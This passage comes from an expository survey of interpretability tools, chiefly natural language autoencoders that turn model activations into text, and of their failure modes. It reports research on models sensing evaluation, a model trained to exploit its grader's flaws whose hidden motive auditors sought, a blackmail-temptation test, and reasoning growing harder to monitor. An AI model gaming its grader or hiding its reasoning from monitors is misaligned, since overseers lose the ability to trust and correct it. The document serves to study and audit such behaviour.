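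Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder, needs no questions. It consists of two language models derived from the one under study. A verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a few paragraphs of text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation *ĥ*. Training reduces the average squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

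This procedure doesn't require the text to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. If the verbaliser mentions a particular king whenever a passage concerns Korean court records, the reconstructor can learn that his name stands for such records, even if the passage never mentions him.

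The training target can also fail to reward a true description. All the activations have length 1, and the best reconstruction from a text points in the average direction of the activations that the text fits. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations, pointing left, right, up and down. Their average is zero, and the expected squared error is 2 whatever the reconstructor outputs. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the description earns no reward.

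Lek and colleagues checked the claims in descriptions from four released autoencoders against the text the model had been reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Yet another language model that saw only the descriptions could answer questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, with 79–86% accuracy. The check compared the descriptions with the text and not with the model's internal state, so some unsupported claims may reflect things the model had inferred.

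### Checking a description without the right answer

Researchers can test these tools on properties whose true values they know. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language, a book's historical period and a blogger's age group. The model was usually more accurate when reading descriptions of its own activations than when reading the text. The descriptions therefore helped it use information that it had used poorly when given the text.

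No answer key exists for whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions in ways that should strengthen or weaken this belief and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this belief on 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic never raised the rate. Adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations raised it, and subtracting the direction lowered it.

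This is sensible evidence, but other explanations are possible. A realistic rewrite makes a question look less like an exam, so the verbaliser might be responding to style and not to a belief. Adding a direction avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same, but it also inserts the concept that the verbaliser then reports. The percentages also depend on the counting rule, which treated a transcript as positive if any of 50 sampled descriptions showed awareness. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per description would produce false alarms in about 5% of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only to compare conditions, and say that a rate of 20% does not mean a credence of 20%.

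Editing a description provides a causal test. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but mentioned a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. This suggests that the description had captured something the model used in choosing. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the team could not readily reproduce it through the public version of the model.

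*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes claims that are true from claims that are grounded in the activation. A verbaliser that recognises a passage about Paris could add from its own knowledge that the city is in France, even if the activation contained nothing about France. The claim would pass a fact-check but reveal nothing about the model under study.

### What a reading can leave out

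A correct description of one activation may miss what the model represents elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the automatic grader used during its training. Descriptions from an autoencoder fitted just before the model's midpoint mentioned this motive. Descriptions from one fitted two thirds of the way through the model mentioned some of the resulting habits but never the motive. An auditor with only the second autoencoder would have seen the habits and could easily have concluded that they had no common cause.

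The results also depend on which tokens are examined. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the autoencoder's descriptions showed suspicion in fewer transcripts than the written reasoning did. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, but even descriptions of the tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it. The absence of a thought from the descriptions is therefore weak evidence that it is absent from the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the tool may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

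More training does not reliably make descriptions more useful to an auditor. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions became less informative about a book's historical period and the method behind a mathematical answer, even while reconstruction kept improving. Training can replace information that helps an auditor with information that helps the reconstructor.

A reading can also be correct but irrelevant to what the model does, as with the most accurate probe on the Mess3 network. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several tools, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. A tool may show what a model represents without showing which of those representations drive its next action.

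### Reasons to expect readable states

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a general reason for optimism about reading internal states. It holds that most physical systems affect distant things only through a small amount of summary information, and that people and many kinds of learning system will converge on concepts that capture this information. For example, a gas contains a vast number of molecules, but its effects on its surroundings depend almost entirely on a few quantities such as temperature and pressure.

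The hypothesis applies to the glider because no real predictor could store every possible history of the grid, and one with limited memory would gain a great deal by treating a glider as a single object with a position and one of four shapes. The predictor's state would then be easy to translate, and a preference for simple reporters might select the translator over the human simulator. The networks that learned Othello boards and elliptical orbits fit the hypothesis. Those that tracked shuffled objects by combining groups of instructions fit it less well, since their intermediate states were not the arrangements a person would follow. The hypothesis concerns concepts that are useful to many systems, so it gives less reassurance about whatever else a very capable predictor learns.

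Many interpretability tools are built on assumptions about the form of a network's internal states. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, are designed on the assumption that only a few features are active at once. Simplex instead wants to use theory to derive the form of the states from the structure of the training data, and so describe a network's computation in the network's own terms. Its researchers worked out the fractal for Mess3 and the disc for the Bloch Walk before looking for them, which makes it much less likely that they merely found a pattern they had hoped to see. This is an advantage over searching activations for familiar concepts, but so far it depends on knowing the process that generated the data. The theory can also predict the shape of a state without identifying a human concept that matches it, and Simplex concedes that the more general states, which need not be probabilities,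 are "harder to interpret".

An unreliable reading can still be useful if something else can confirm it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the reply began, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, so the finding no longer depended on the descriptions. In the audit of the model that exploited its grader, automated investigators with the autoencoder but no access to the training data found the hidden motive in only 12–15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for those using other tools.

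Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards this view. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for judging methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks connected to those problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, from the long-term aim of fully explaining networks to research likely to help within 6 to 18 months.

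Lindsey is concerned that written reasoning will become a poorer guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers will have to rely more on readings of models' internal states, despite their faults.

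In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a linear map that translates activations into words and found that it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. Part of the improvement came from discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings and filtering out words that seemed spurious. This makes the output clearer, but an activation that is important to the model's computation and corresponds to no familiar word could look much like noise.
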